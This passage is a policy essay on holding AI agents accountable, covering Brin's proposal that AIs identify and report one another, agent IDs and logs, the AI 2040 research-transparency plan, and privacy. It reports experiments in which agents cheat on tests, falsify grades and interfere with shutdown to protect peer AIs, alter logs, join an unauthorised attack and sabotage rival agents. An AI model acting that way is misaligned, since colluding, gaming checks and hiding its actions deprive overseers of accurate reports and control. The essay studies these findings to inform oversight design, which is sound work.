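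Schneier wrote about governments, but his rule extends naturally to a company that can launch tens of thousands of agents. It suggests treating the company's own agents differently from its customers. The agents have no private lives, and opening their logs to inspection would mostly reduce the power of the company, which is the stronger party, though some logs hold other people's secrets or dangerous instructions. Opening customers' chatbot conversations would expose their private lives and mostly reduce the power of the weaker party. The outside researchers who traced the RubyGems flood to OpenAI in 2026 did roughly what Brin hoped citizens would do together, and they did it without reading anyone's private messages.

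Brin's open city would do little, however, about the people who worry Bostrom. The diner who might stare and the officer who might bully a suspect both behave because they fear exposure. Members of the apocalyptic residual do not care about exposure, so somebody has to stop them before they act, and volunteers cannot guarantee that they will be watching the right camera at the right moment. Public cameras could even make things worse, because if a weapon were as easy to build as the one in Bostrom's story, footage of one person building it would teach everyone watching how to do it.

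## AI agents that identify and report one another

Other AI systems might be able to watch a million AI agents, which no team of people could do. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), Brin takes his argument that rival elites keep one another honest and applies it to AI. He expects that soon only AIs will be fast enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying, so he wants them to compete and report one another's misconduct.

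### The soul kernel

According to Brin, people usually imagine that a few companies or governments will control AI, that copies of it will spread throughout the internet, or that it will merge into a single ruler like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He compares these outcomes to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and thinks none of them offers a way to limit the harm AI does. He proposes instead that people give AIs incentives to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name and a physical address.

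Anyone could forge a name that is only a code, so Brin would tie each AI's name to a particular machine. To be trusted, an AI above some level of ability would have to keep a "Soul Kernel" in the memory of a specific computer, though most of its work could happen elsewhere. The kernel would work like a driving licence. A customer, a company or a rival AI could query that computer to confirm they were dealing with a registered individual, which they could later accuse if something went wrong. Weaker AIs would need a stronger one to vouch for them.

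People, institutions and other AIs would refuse to do business with any AI that failed this check. An AI that lost its kernel, for instance because a court took it away, would have to find another trusted host or become an outlaw. AIs would earn rewards, such as more memory or processing power, for exposing misconduct that was then stopped. Brin does not want to define misconduct in advance and declines to design the courts. He ends by saying he doesn't know whether the scheme will work.

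A system in which AI agents identify and report one another works only if people can tell AIs apart, rival AIs don't collude, someone can check the reports, and refusing to deal with unidentified AIs is enough to enforce the rules. AIs, or the people who run them, also need a reason to join.

### Whose agent, and which agent

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a homeowner who lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and recruits some cheap open-weight agents. Three months later, two FBI agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody claims the version of the first agent that appears in the log, and the cheap agents no longer exist.

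An investigator looking into dangerous activity by an AI agent would need to know both which agent acted and who was behind it. Thin identity links an AI's action to the person or company behind it, much as banks must verify who their customers are. Thick identity singles out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals that a penalty could influence.

Some legal scholars think the law only needs to divide responsibility among humans, which requires only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent's owner may be bankrupt, abroad or dead, and that even a careful owner cannot check every decision an agent makes. They compare holding only humans responsible to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but could never punish the employee. The comparison holds only if AI agents respond to penalties as people do. Arbel and colleagues expect this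 because agents already change their plans when one option becomes less advantageous.

Copying shows how much the two kinds of identity differ. Suppose a furniture company's purchasing agent, registered as F-20, copies itself at noon so that four copies can negotiate with four suppliers at once. At 12:10 the third copy breaks into a supplier's server and reads a competitor's prices. At 12:20 it finishes its task and ceases to exist. The supplier discovers the break-in the next morning.

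Thin identity still works after an agent is copied if every copy has to carry the original's registration, as this one did. The supplier traces F-20 to the furniture company and demands compensation. Brin's kernel would let the supplier query the company's computer and confirm that F-20 is real, but the answer would be the same for all four copies, so it would not show which one broke in.

Numbering the copies from F-20.1 to F-20.4 would identify F-20.3 as the one that broke in. But F-20.3 no longer exists, so nobody can penalise it, and suspending the whole of F-20 would penalise three copies that did nothing wrong. Suspending them all makes sense if the four had the same goals and any of them would have broken in given the chance, because they are then effectively one agent, but not if F-20.3 had read a malicious instruction on the supplier's website that the others never saw.

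Arbel and colleagues illustrate both mistakes with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If everyone blames Anna for whatever either twin does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment never deters Betty. If both twins are happy whenever either succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes. Brin's rewards have a similar weakness, because a group of copies with a shared goal may gain overall if F-20.1 reports F-20.3 and receives extra processing power.

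Brin is right to want hardware involved. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that nobody can enforce an agent's uniqueness without binding each copy to hardware. But it adds that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so verifying an agent's identity does not guarantee how it will behave.

### IDs, logs and standards

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less ambitious system than Brin's, in which an agent's significant outputs, such as a purchase or a request to a website, would carry an identifier. The identifier could point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent may use and the people responsible for it. If several people reported a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut the agent down.

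Activity logs would record what the agent received and did. Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can build agents to produce detailed records automatically, which is hard to ask of human employees. Chan and colleagues propose that both the company running the agent and the services it visits keep logs, with more detail where the risk is higher. They also describe real-time monitoring, in which software checks each action as it happens and nobody has to store the record.

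Standards bodies are still some way from this. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources, including the main standards, and found none that covers an agent's identity from registration to retirement. The most mature standard is SPIFFE, which issues short-lived certificates to running programs. It can confirm that a trusted program is making a request but does not govern what the program may do. OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, covers a person delegating a task to an agent, but not a chain in which that agent passes part of the task to a second agent, which passes it to a third.

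Governments have mostly issued guidance. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an agent standards initiative in February. A concept paper from the US standards agency NIST names five areas to work on but does not explain how to build anything. Companies are behind too. According to figures in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. When agents share a key, the log shows the key but not which agent used it.

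### Who can look up the owner

An agent ID does not have to reveal the owner to everyone. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define identity binding as checking who somebody is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They stress that the link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it when there is a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

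Suppose an agent floods a charity's donation page with fraudulent payments. The charity could trace it under either of these designs:

| | Public register | Sealed register |
|---|---|---|
| What the charity sees at once | The agent's ID and its owner's name | The agent's ID, and confirmation that a real person or company is responsible |
| How it gets the name | It already has it | It sends its evidence to the intermediary, and an independent adjudicator approves the request |
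| Who else can learn the name | Everyone | Only those whom the adjudicator allows |
| Main weakness | Every honest owner is exposed too | Delay, and the risk that the intermediary leaks or abuses its records |

The difference matters most for owners who have done nothing wrong. If an owner's agent visits a debt adviser or a cancer clinic, a public register lets anyone who sees the visit connect it to the owner's name. Chan and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that as agents take over people's tasks, information about agents becomes information about their users. They recommend giving investigators only as much detail as they need, starting with statistics, then records without names, and names only after investigators show a compelling need, get a third party's approval, or both.

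A sealed register doesn't have to slow the response to an attack. The charity can block the ID immediately, and the company running the agent can stop it, before anyone outside learns who owns it. Brin does not say who could look up an AI's owner, so his scheme could use either design. The sealed register seems clearly better for agents that act for private individuals.

### Whether AIs report or protect one another

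Brin needs AIs that would sooner expose another AI than help it. In the experiments so far, much has depended on the model.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, assembled 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth whose messages the researchers scripted. The three agents each received a coding task in which one of five tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass all five. In a third of the teams, the scripted teammate said that it had cheated and that everyone does. The researchers checked whether the other agents mentioned this in their final reports to the user.

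Agents running two of Anthropic's Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of reports, compared with 0% to 20% for the other five models. One of these five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the teammate's message and so had nothing to report. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the team chat made no reliable difference, with 31% reporting the cheating when warned and 29% when not.

The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. Some of the others cheated more after a teammate confessed to cheating. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when the teammate was silent and 98% after the teammate confessed, but only 45% when the teammate said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. These results suggest that reporting comes from honesty more than from rivalry. However, the researchers offered no rewards and put the agents on the same team, so they did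 not test the incentives Brin has in mind.

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work together to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had a message board, direct messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. The technology site tbreak reported that one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and that within 27 minutes fake proofs had spread across the remaining problems. Without human prompting, other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers, boycotted the task and filed complaints.

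That is encouraging for Brin, because the agents policed one another without any reward. It also shows that agents with identical weights can behave differently, which makes thick identity harder. But nobody was monitoring the complaint box, and the cheating continued.

Other results point the opposite way. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown if done properly, such as grading its poor work. The researchers told the models only about their past dealings with the other AI and never asked them to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it anyway, for example by falsifying the grade or interfering with the shutdown. They did this more often for cooperative peers, and the highest rate was 99%.

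The researchers suggested that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). The first explanation looks more likely, because when other researchers repeated part of the experiment with a human employee who would be fired, the four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This is still a problem for a scheme that takes away an offender's kernel, since a model that is reluctant to get another agent shut down may also be reluctant to report one. Models might report more often if the penalty were milder.

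The break-in at Hugging Face is the largest real case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that 533 agents were active on the unauthorised message board while the attack was growing, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

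Brin could fairly reply that these agents were not the rivals he has in mind. About 95% of them were copies of one research model, many faced the same obstacle, and OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. The case therefore shows what can happen when AIs are not separate individuals with competing interests. It does not show that AIs from competing companies would collude, but it is a reason to test for collusion before relying on them to report one another.

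Developers could try to create rivalry by giving agents conflicting goals. Anthropic's researchers did this with three groups of Claude agents on one machine, telling each group to convert the same software into a different programming language. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) reports that the groups attacked one another to compete for workspace. The conflicting goals created rivalry, but also led to sabotage, which somebody would have to police under Brin's scheme. Anthropic also notes that agents still struggle to treat one another as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals, which is the relationship Brin wants them to have.

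### Checking a report

A scheme that pays for reports also pays for false ones that succeed. Suppose an accepted report earns R units of computing power, a rejected one costs F, and a false report has a probability p of fooling the court. Lying pays when

p × R > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (R + F)

If an AI gains 100 units for a report that succeeds and loses 50 for one that fails, it profits from lying when more than a third of its false reports succeed. Raising the penalty to 400 raises that threshold to 80%. But an honest AI with a 60% chance of proving its case would then expect to lose 100 units by reporting, so it would keep quiet. Brin mentions no penalty for false reports. Whatever the penalty, the scheme needs a court that is good at telling true reports from false ones.

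Checking whether an agent misbehaved is easiest when the misconduct leaves something anyone can test. The DeepMind agents could examine a fake proof, and Ozer and colleagues could run software to see whether an agent had cheated. Checking is much harder when the evidence is a log, which an agent may have altered. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered some entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones. This is a good reason for the services that agents visit to keep their own logs, so that a court can compare two records.

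The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the evidence. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI in six days, and their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it. The similarity between the analysis agents and the agents they reviewed was one of the investigators' main worries, whereas Brin thinks AIs will make good watchers because they are made of the same stuff as the AIs they watch.

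Vouching has a similar problem. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate. An AI that vouches for weaker AIs would therefore need something to lose if it is wrong.

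### Refusing to deal, and reasons to join

Refusing service to unidentified agents would have helped RubyGems. With reliable IDs, it could have blocked one owner's agents instead of closing sign-ups to everyone, and it would have had a way to find out who owned them. This would not have required thick identity or rewards. The rule helps less against break-ins, because intruders don't request service.

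A website can refuse unidentified agents only if it can tell them from people, and Chan and colleagues (2025) note that the puzzles usually used for this are unreliable. The site might then have to ask every visitor for identification, so a system meant to make AI accountable would reduce human privacy. A credential that proves only that a real person is responsible would limit that loss of privacy.

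Getting agent IDs widely adopted is also difficult. If a tenth of agents carry IDs, a shop that requires them turns away the other nine-tenths. Arbel and colleagues add that everyone who uses AI agents risks liability for what the agents do, and so would prefer, other things being equal, agents that are hard to trace.

Brin asks why a very intelligent AI would cooperate. In one answer, he cites the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf's point that AIs could never become citizens if a bank controlled them or they could copy themselves without limit, because nobody could sensibly give them a vote. He also hopes AIs will see that mutual accountability is in their own interest. Both answers assume that AIs want a long-term place in society, which may not be true of an agent that exists for twenty minutes to negotiate with a supplier.

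The promise of more computing power is a better motive, because an agent can use computing power for almost any goal. But this reward conflicts with another part of Brin's plan, which relies on the AIs staying roughly equal in strength. If the AIs that file the most successful reports receive the most computing power, they will soon become stronger than the others. An AI that wanted power for bad reasons would also have a strong incentive to report its rivals.

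Arbel and colleagues' solution also relies on AIs' need for resources. They propose the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. Its owners' names would be on record, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate to have legal effect. The AIs in charge would choose their subordinates carefully, because a bad choice could lose them the money and computing power they need, and A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of both.

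The A-corp scheme handles copying better than Brin's kernel does, because a court can fine an A-corp without deciding how many agents are inside it. But the scheme improves behaviour partly by letting badly run A-corps fail, which is tolerable when the harm is fraud and much less so when it is catastrophic. The authors also doubt that enough people would adopt the scheme voluntarily, so they want laws that require it, enforced where AIs need access to markets or computing power. Their plan therefore relies on the slow regulation that Brin hoped to avoid.

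Neither plan covers someone who runs an open-weight model privately and doesn't need to deal with anyone who checks IDs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for such deployments, but only large deployments use enough computing power to stand out.

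## Publishing frontier AI research: the AI 2040 proposal and its critics

An agent's ID is useful only after the model behind it has been trained. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed publishing the research that produces the models. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do about AI. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and subtitles it "The least bad plan we currently know of".

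In the AI 2040 scenario, American and Chinese leaders agree to Plan A, a deal that delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), each country moves almost all its AI chips into licensed data centres that the other's auditors may inspect, and the two then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who wrote the essay, is not a neutral source, because he co-wrote the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and contributed some of the text of this one.

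Each government would learn from inspections how the other uses its compute. The plan's transparency rules would also make the research public.

### Three requirements and four options

The AI Futures Project wants any transparency arrangement to meet three requirements. Each government must be able to check that the other is keeping the deal without trusting it. Model weights must be safe even from another country's spies, because thieves could misuse a stolen model or use it to speed up a covert project (AI development hidden from those entitled to inspect it). The public must keep its access to leading models, because the group thinks people learn far more from using a model than from reading its test results.

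AI 2040 considers four arrangements. Total research transparency, which it prefers, would publish nearly all frontier research immediately, including code, algorithms and experiments, but keep model weights secret. Filtered transparency would put the researchers and their chips inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The researchers could leave, and finished models and reports approved by both governments could be released. Algorithmic security would also keep the researchers inside and cut off their communications, because people can memorise an algorithm. A shutdown would ban AI research that needs a lot of compute.

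| Option | What outsiders learn about the research | New training runs? | Share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything, at once | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Whatever the approved reports contain | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | There is no large-scale research to see | No | None, since nobody develops new ones |

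### Inside the research data centres

Total research transparency depends on separating two kinds of data centre. Inference centres would run only approved models. Anyone could send them requests, but only verified model outputs could leave. Research centres would host training and experiments. AI companies would still own and run them, several to a campus, while American and Chinese auditors made sure each company logged its work.

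Suppose a company's researcher tries a new way of training a model to do long calculations. The logs go into two internal databases, one opaque and one transparent. The opaque database holds the weights, some of the training data, some of the settings, and the numbers the model computes as it runs. No human, including the company's own staff, can look at it directly. The transparent database holds everything else, including the code, the prompts and the model's written reasoning, but only people on the campus can open it.

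A professor on another continent can request the code. Once the code leaves the campus, a copy goes into a third database, which is public and free. The professor could also rent compute on the campus, run an experiment on a half-trained version of the model, or have an AI search the transparent internal database and write a report. The public database would record these requests too.

All the data leaving a campus has to fit through a connection of about one megabyte a second, and people bid for space on it at auction. That is roughly a million characters of text every second, so the code for a new algorithm could leave almost at once. Weights are much bigger. For a model with a trillion of them, stored at one byte each:

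10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

Alexander writes that smuggling a model's weights out over the network would take decades. A cap of one megabyte a second would let through about 630 terabytes in twenty years, so he must be assuming either much larger models or a tighter limit. For a model of today's size, the cap alone is a fairly weak defence. The publicity probably matters more, because a thief would have to outbid everyone else for days while anyone could examine the data being sent.

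### The case for publishing

The AI Futures Project's main argument is that publishing research would let outsiders check safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for some use. Regulators have to decide whether to believe these arguments, but at present the only experts with the latest evidence work for the companies they are trying to regulate. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, since they would be eager to point out a competitor's recklessness, but all the companies would still share an interest in light regulation. If the evidence were public, anyone could find mistakes in a safety case, and courts and legislatures could judge whether the regulator was being fair.

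In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the current alternative to publication. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The answers came through lawyers and communications staff, and for months only a handful of people at METR could discuss them. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked.

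This is good evidence that outside evaluators now see too little, though it doesn't show that everyone needs to see everything. METR's difficulties would mostly disappear if evaluators had full access and could talk freely to other experts. The evaluator expects to end up with an arrangement like this, based on outside auditing, and calls total research transparency "a very tall order".

Publication should also weaken the motive to race. Suppose a training method costs a company $1 billion to develop and would win $3 billion of business from rivals if kept secret. If the rivals can copy it the same day, no customers move and the company loses its $1 billion. The AI Futures Project applies this to models that would reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers think it would be a shame to lose the readable text, but each company has a reason to explore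 neuralese in case its competitors do. With total transparency, each company could see that the others were not exploring it.

Compulsory disclosure would reduce the incentive to develop new methods but not eliminate it, because a company with more chips than its rivals can still profit by using a shared method on a larger scale. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who works at an AI company, objects that the requirement would discourage innovation. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project agrees but calls this "a feature, not a bug", since nobody can erase a discovered algorithm from people's memories.

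The group also expects publication to stop companies and governments from secretly training a model to serve them. A model with a hidden loyalty might favour its maker's political allies, or obey its maker in a crisis. The plan calls for publishing a record of every step of training. The group overstates the effect when it says this "basically kills" the threat, because most of the training data would stay in the opaque database, where only AIs could fully audit it, as one member conceded in a discussion below the reply to Krier. Training data is an obvious place to hide a loyalty. Another participant would rather have the weights than the code and data, because researchers have more tools for examining weights. Under the plan, outsiders could at least run their own experiments on the model, which is much more than they can do now.

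Finally, publishing algorithms would let other companies catch up, so that no single company or country controlled the best AI. The group predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. But a company without chips can do little with an algorithm. Krier cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms have mattered less, relative to compute, since about 2018. The predicted spread therefore depends at least as much on how the deal distributes chips as on publication.

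### What leaks, and to whom

Publishing research also gives it to covert projects. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it fears bad regulation more. By its estimates, which it calls very rough, total transparency would leak about two-thirds of algorithmic progress. Filtered transparency would still leak nearly half, mostly through what researchers remember when they go home. On these estimates, total transparency would leak only about 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency, but 53 points more than algorithmic security.

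The estimates don't account for when a covert project gets an algorithm, as the authors recognise when they ask security experts for better estimates. An algorithm is more useful to a covert project on the day it is discovered than if it leaks three years later, so the real gap between the first two options may be wider than 20 points.

Some people think advanced AI research should be restricted instead of published. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their ideas, as Google's did in 2017 when they published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The reader warned that someone could publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and controls on large data centres would then achieve little. The reader proposed limiting advanced knowledge to researchers with security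 clearance, making it a serious crime to spread, and having the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories.

One AI 2040 author replied that restricting what researchers may say would harm public understanding of the risks, but was open to the idea if there were enough political support. Another participant warned that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

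One episode in the scenario supports the worry that publishing research could help covert projects. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning on the job. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice immediately, American regulators become alarmed, and the two countries' presidents eventually agree on a ban. Transparency has exposed the danger, but the results are already public, and the scenario acknowledges that this kind of AI would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The ban can stop licensed data centres from taking the work further, but anyone who has read the results can still use them.

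The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects to the same episode for a different reason. The presidents reach their ban by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other, because the deal contains no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. Publication would give both governments the facts, but whoever has more leverage would determine the outcome. One of the plan's writers replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better idea, and thought that muddling through with good information would still be better than the present situation. That seems right, but a country might hesitate to sign a deal that reveals its research without knowing what its rival could then demand.

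The AI Futures Project concedes two other drawbacks. Companies that had to publish their results might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour. The leading companies and much of the US government's executive branch would also probably oppose the idea, since it would hand their lead to competitors and to China. Perhaps for this reason, the project does not insist on it. One author wrote that total research transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that weaker versions would fit the plan too.

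The AI Futures Project has since proposed a more limited form of transparency in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), with rules for American companies alone. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. The safety requirement would start at about 5%. Auditors would not need to decide whether each project was really about safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors.

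AI 2040 acknowledges that too much openness could make the published research less useful, because companies would keep their newest algorithms out of any experiment they had to publish. It would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. This problem arises because only part of the research is published. Under total transparency, the newest algorithms would already be public, so companies would have no reason to leave them out.

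### Chips and controlled medicines

Many critics ignored the research rules and called the plan a global panopticon. Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the US or China halt them.

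Alexander compares this to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug. Manufacturers and pharmacies must also register, submit to inspections and guard against theft. The rules annoy doctors and patients and contribute to occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and few people think they live in a dystopia because of them. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced identity checks on chipmakers' customers, and on those customers' customers, with almost no public protest.

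The comparison works well for registration and inspection, which affect a few very large companies. It works less well for the halting software, because no foreign rival can cut off America's supply of Xanax. Krier worries about the powers these measures would give governments at home. He argues that the plan's checks would catch a country breaking the deal but would not stop a government from abusing its new access.

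The AI Futures Project replies that the US president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, block a model with export controls, and find out what is happening in a data centre. A reader answers that using those powers takes a lot of political capital and that the government may lose in court. The reader has a point, because a power that a government must fight for each time is weaker than one already built into the equipment.

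### Who could read the conversations

The medicine rules also include a database of who has bought which controlled drugs, which every doctor in the state can see. Alexander's example thus involves some surveillance of individuals, but it does not involve recording what patients tell their psychiatrists. Conversations with AI are closer to what patients tell their psychiatrists, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* concentrates on them. The plan would place taps on the networks of inference centres to check that they are not secretly training models. The essay argues that governments could then easily read almost anything people ask an AI, in a future where businesses, engineers and political candidates all depend on AI.

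The plan's answer is zero data retention, which means that a provider commits not to store users' prompts and outputs. The plan sorts uses of AI by risk. AIs that do AI research would stay in the research centres under special controls. AIs that build robots or chips, or do research relevant to engineered pandemics, would run in inference centres that keep full records. Everything else, including ordinary chatbots and most office work, could run with zero data retention, although software would still screen requests for misuse.

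The critic thinks this protection is limited, and gives three worldwide caps in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 AI chip. Inference with full zero data retention could use 100,000. A "probabilistic" version, which presumably keeps a random sample, could use 100 million, and inference without any such protection could use 100 billion. The AI Futures Project does not dispute these figures in its reply, and the plan allows full zero data retention only for models behind the frontier.

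If the world used all three allowances, full protection would cover one-millionth of the compute and probabilistic protection about a thousandth. Early on, with 50 million H100-equivalents for inference, full protection could cover only 0.2%, but everything else would fit within the probabilistic limit. The critic's claim that the vast majority of inference would have no protection therefore applies to the later years of the plan, when compute would have expanded enormously and people would depend on AI the most.

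Planned Obsolescence says that customer data would stay hidden from researchers and the public. However, guards would carry unprotected records of high-risk work, and of some ordinary use, from the inference centres to the research centres for safety researchers to study. The plan does not propose publishing people's chats, but it would let people outside the provider see some of them.

The critic also complains about enforcement. If either country cheats on chips, the other can cripple its compute, but a government that starts reading its citizens' conversations faces no comparable penalty. This is probably because the US and China each want to catch the other training a forbidden model, while neither gains much from protecting the other's citizens. Another participant asked why China would agree to Plan A with zero data retention when it could have the same plan without it.

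The author who replied accepted that the two governments could start with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version, but said this was true of every alternative except a shutdown. The author added that the plan would work with much more zero data retention, and that having many AI companies in many countries would give people alternatives. One participant imagined European governments building systems to keep secrets from one another, which ordinary people could use too. The critic doubted that those governments would let foreigners use the systems.

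*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 research proposal, offers a partial remedy. An AI company and its customer would both sign a list of what the monitoring software may look for, and the software would run in protected hardware that rejects any question outside the list. This would restrain the AI company but not a government reading the network directly, because the government would not be a party to the agreement.

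Alexander replies that companies already monitor conversations. Months before a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the killer's account over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. Alexander suggests that only something like Plan A, with its zero data retention, would end this kind of monitoring. But the plan would keep the screening software, and its strongest privacy protection would cover only older models.

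He is right that people have less privacy now than they may think. Still, a company that reads chats and occasionally calls the police is different from a government with direct access to them. As a participant in the debate noted, the US government can currently compel a company to hand over recorded conversations if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing. To get other conversations, it would have to lie to the company about its reasons, which it wouldn't need to do if it had direct access.

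### The ban on new open-weight models

People who distrust both companies and governments can now run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search people's computers for existing models, so Alexander is right that the ban itself involves no surveillance. He thinks companies may stop giving models away even without a ban. Training a recent open-weight model costs more than $100 million, and by 2030 the figure could be $10 billion.

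The AI Futures Project offers published algorithms as a substitute for open weights. It argues that training code is easier to audit than weights, which are still mostly unreadable. Algorithms are also harder to abuse, because training a new model from scratch takes far more compute than removing the safeguards from a finished one. Krier thinks it is misleading to present a plan that bans open weights as supportive of open source.

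Published algorithms could replace some of what open weights provide. They would help researchers understand how a model was made, and help a rival company build its own if it has enough chips. But they would not help a law firm that wants to run a model on its own server to keep its clients' files private. The critic adds that private AI, like encryption, protects even people who rarely use it. If only a few people use it, the government can treat them as suspects, and everyone else loses an option they may need one day.

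Alexander considers the ban a real drawback, and fears that a less idealistic government would adopt it without the duty to publish algorithms. The authors do not seem to consider the ban essential. One of them, replying to the critic, said Plan A would still work without it. He or she thought open weights would probably lead to terrorists engineering pandemics eventually, but hoped that better defences against disease could prevent the worst for long enough.

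## Privacy as protection: revealing only the needed answer

Some technologists argue that privacy is itself a form of security, because a government or company that holds less information has less to abuse and less for thieves to take. People who debate monitoring often treat privacy instead as something citizens give up, at least in part, to be safer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for privacy as security in an April 2025 blog essay, partly as an answer to Brin. According to BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, he wrote that transparency had in practice failed to restrain the powerful, while ordinary people lost their privacy. Crypto News Australia's *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can’t Be Trusted* reports his view that the idea of a transparent but fair society rested on "overly-optimistic assumptions".

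### The security case, premise by premise

The argument starts from the fact that people can steal or misuse stored data. Buterin's example is a back door that only authorised agencies are meant to use. In practice, he says, private companies often hold the data, and it gets out when somebody sells it illegally, hackers break in or a new government takes over. He concludes that it is safest not to gather the data in one place at all. The premise is hard to dispute, but it supports a case against storing data, not against inspecting it, because software can check a message as it passes without keeping a copy.

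Visibility also helps the strong more than the weak, as Schneier argued about the police. Buterin says that "whoever has the information has the power", and gives the secret ballot as an example. If others could see how people voted, they could bribe or threaten them, and voting would become "a very toxic social game" (Buterin 2025, *GETTING SERIOUS ABOUT ETHEREUM PRIVACY*). Like Schneier's rule, this argument supports privacy for an AI company's customers much more than for the company itself.

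Some information is dangerous to spread. A nuclear inspector needs to know that a warhead is real but should not learn how to build one. When Anthropic (2026) released summaries of how people use its Claude models, it disclosed most of the forbidden things users attempted but withheld descriptions of how they got around its safeguards. These cuts affected less than 5% of the categories in each study. On this evidence, the dangerous part may be small, which is a reason for a company to filter what it publishes rather than keep everything secret.

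Finally, the argument assumes that most safety questions have short answers that can be shared without the underlying data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. A doorman who checks a driving licence, by contrast, sees everything on the card when he needs to know only whether the customer is old enough.

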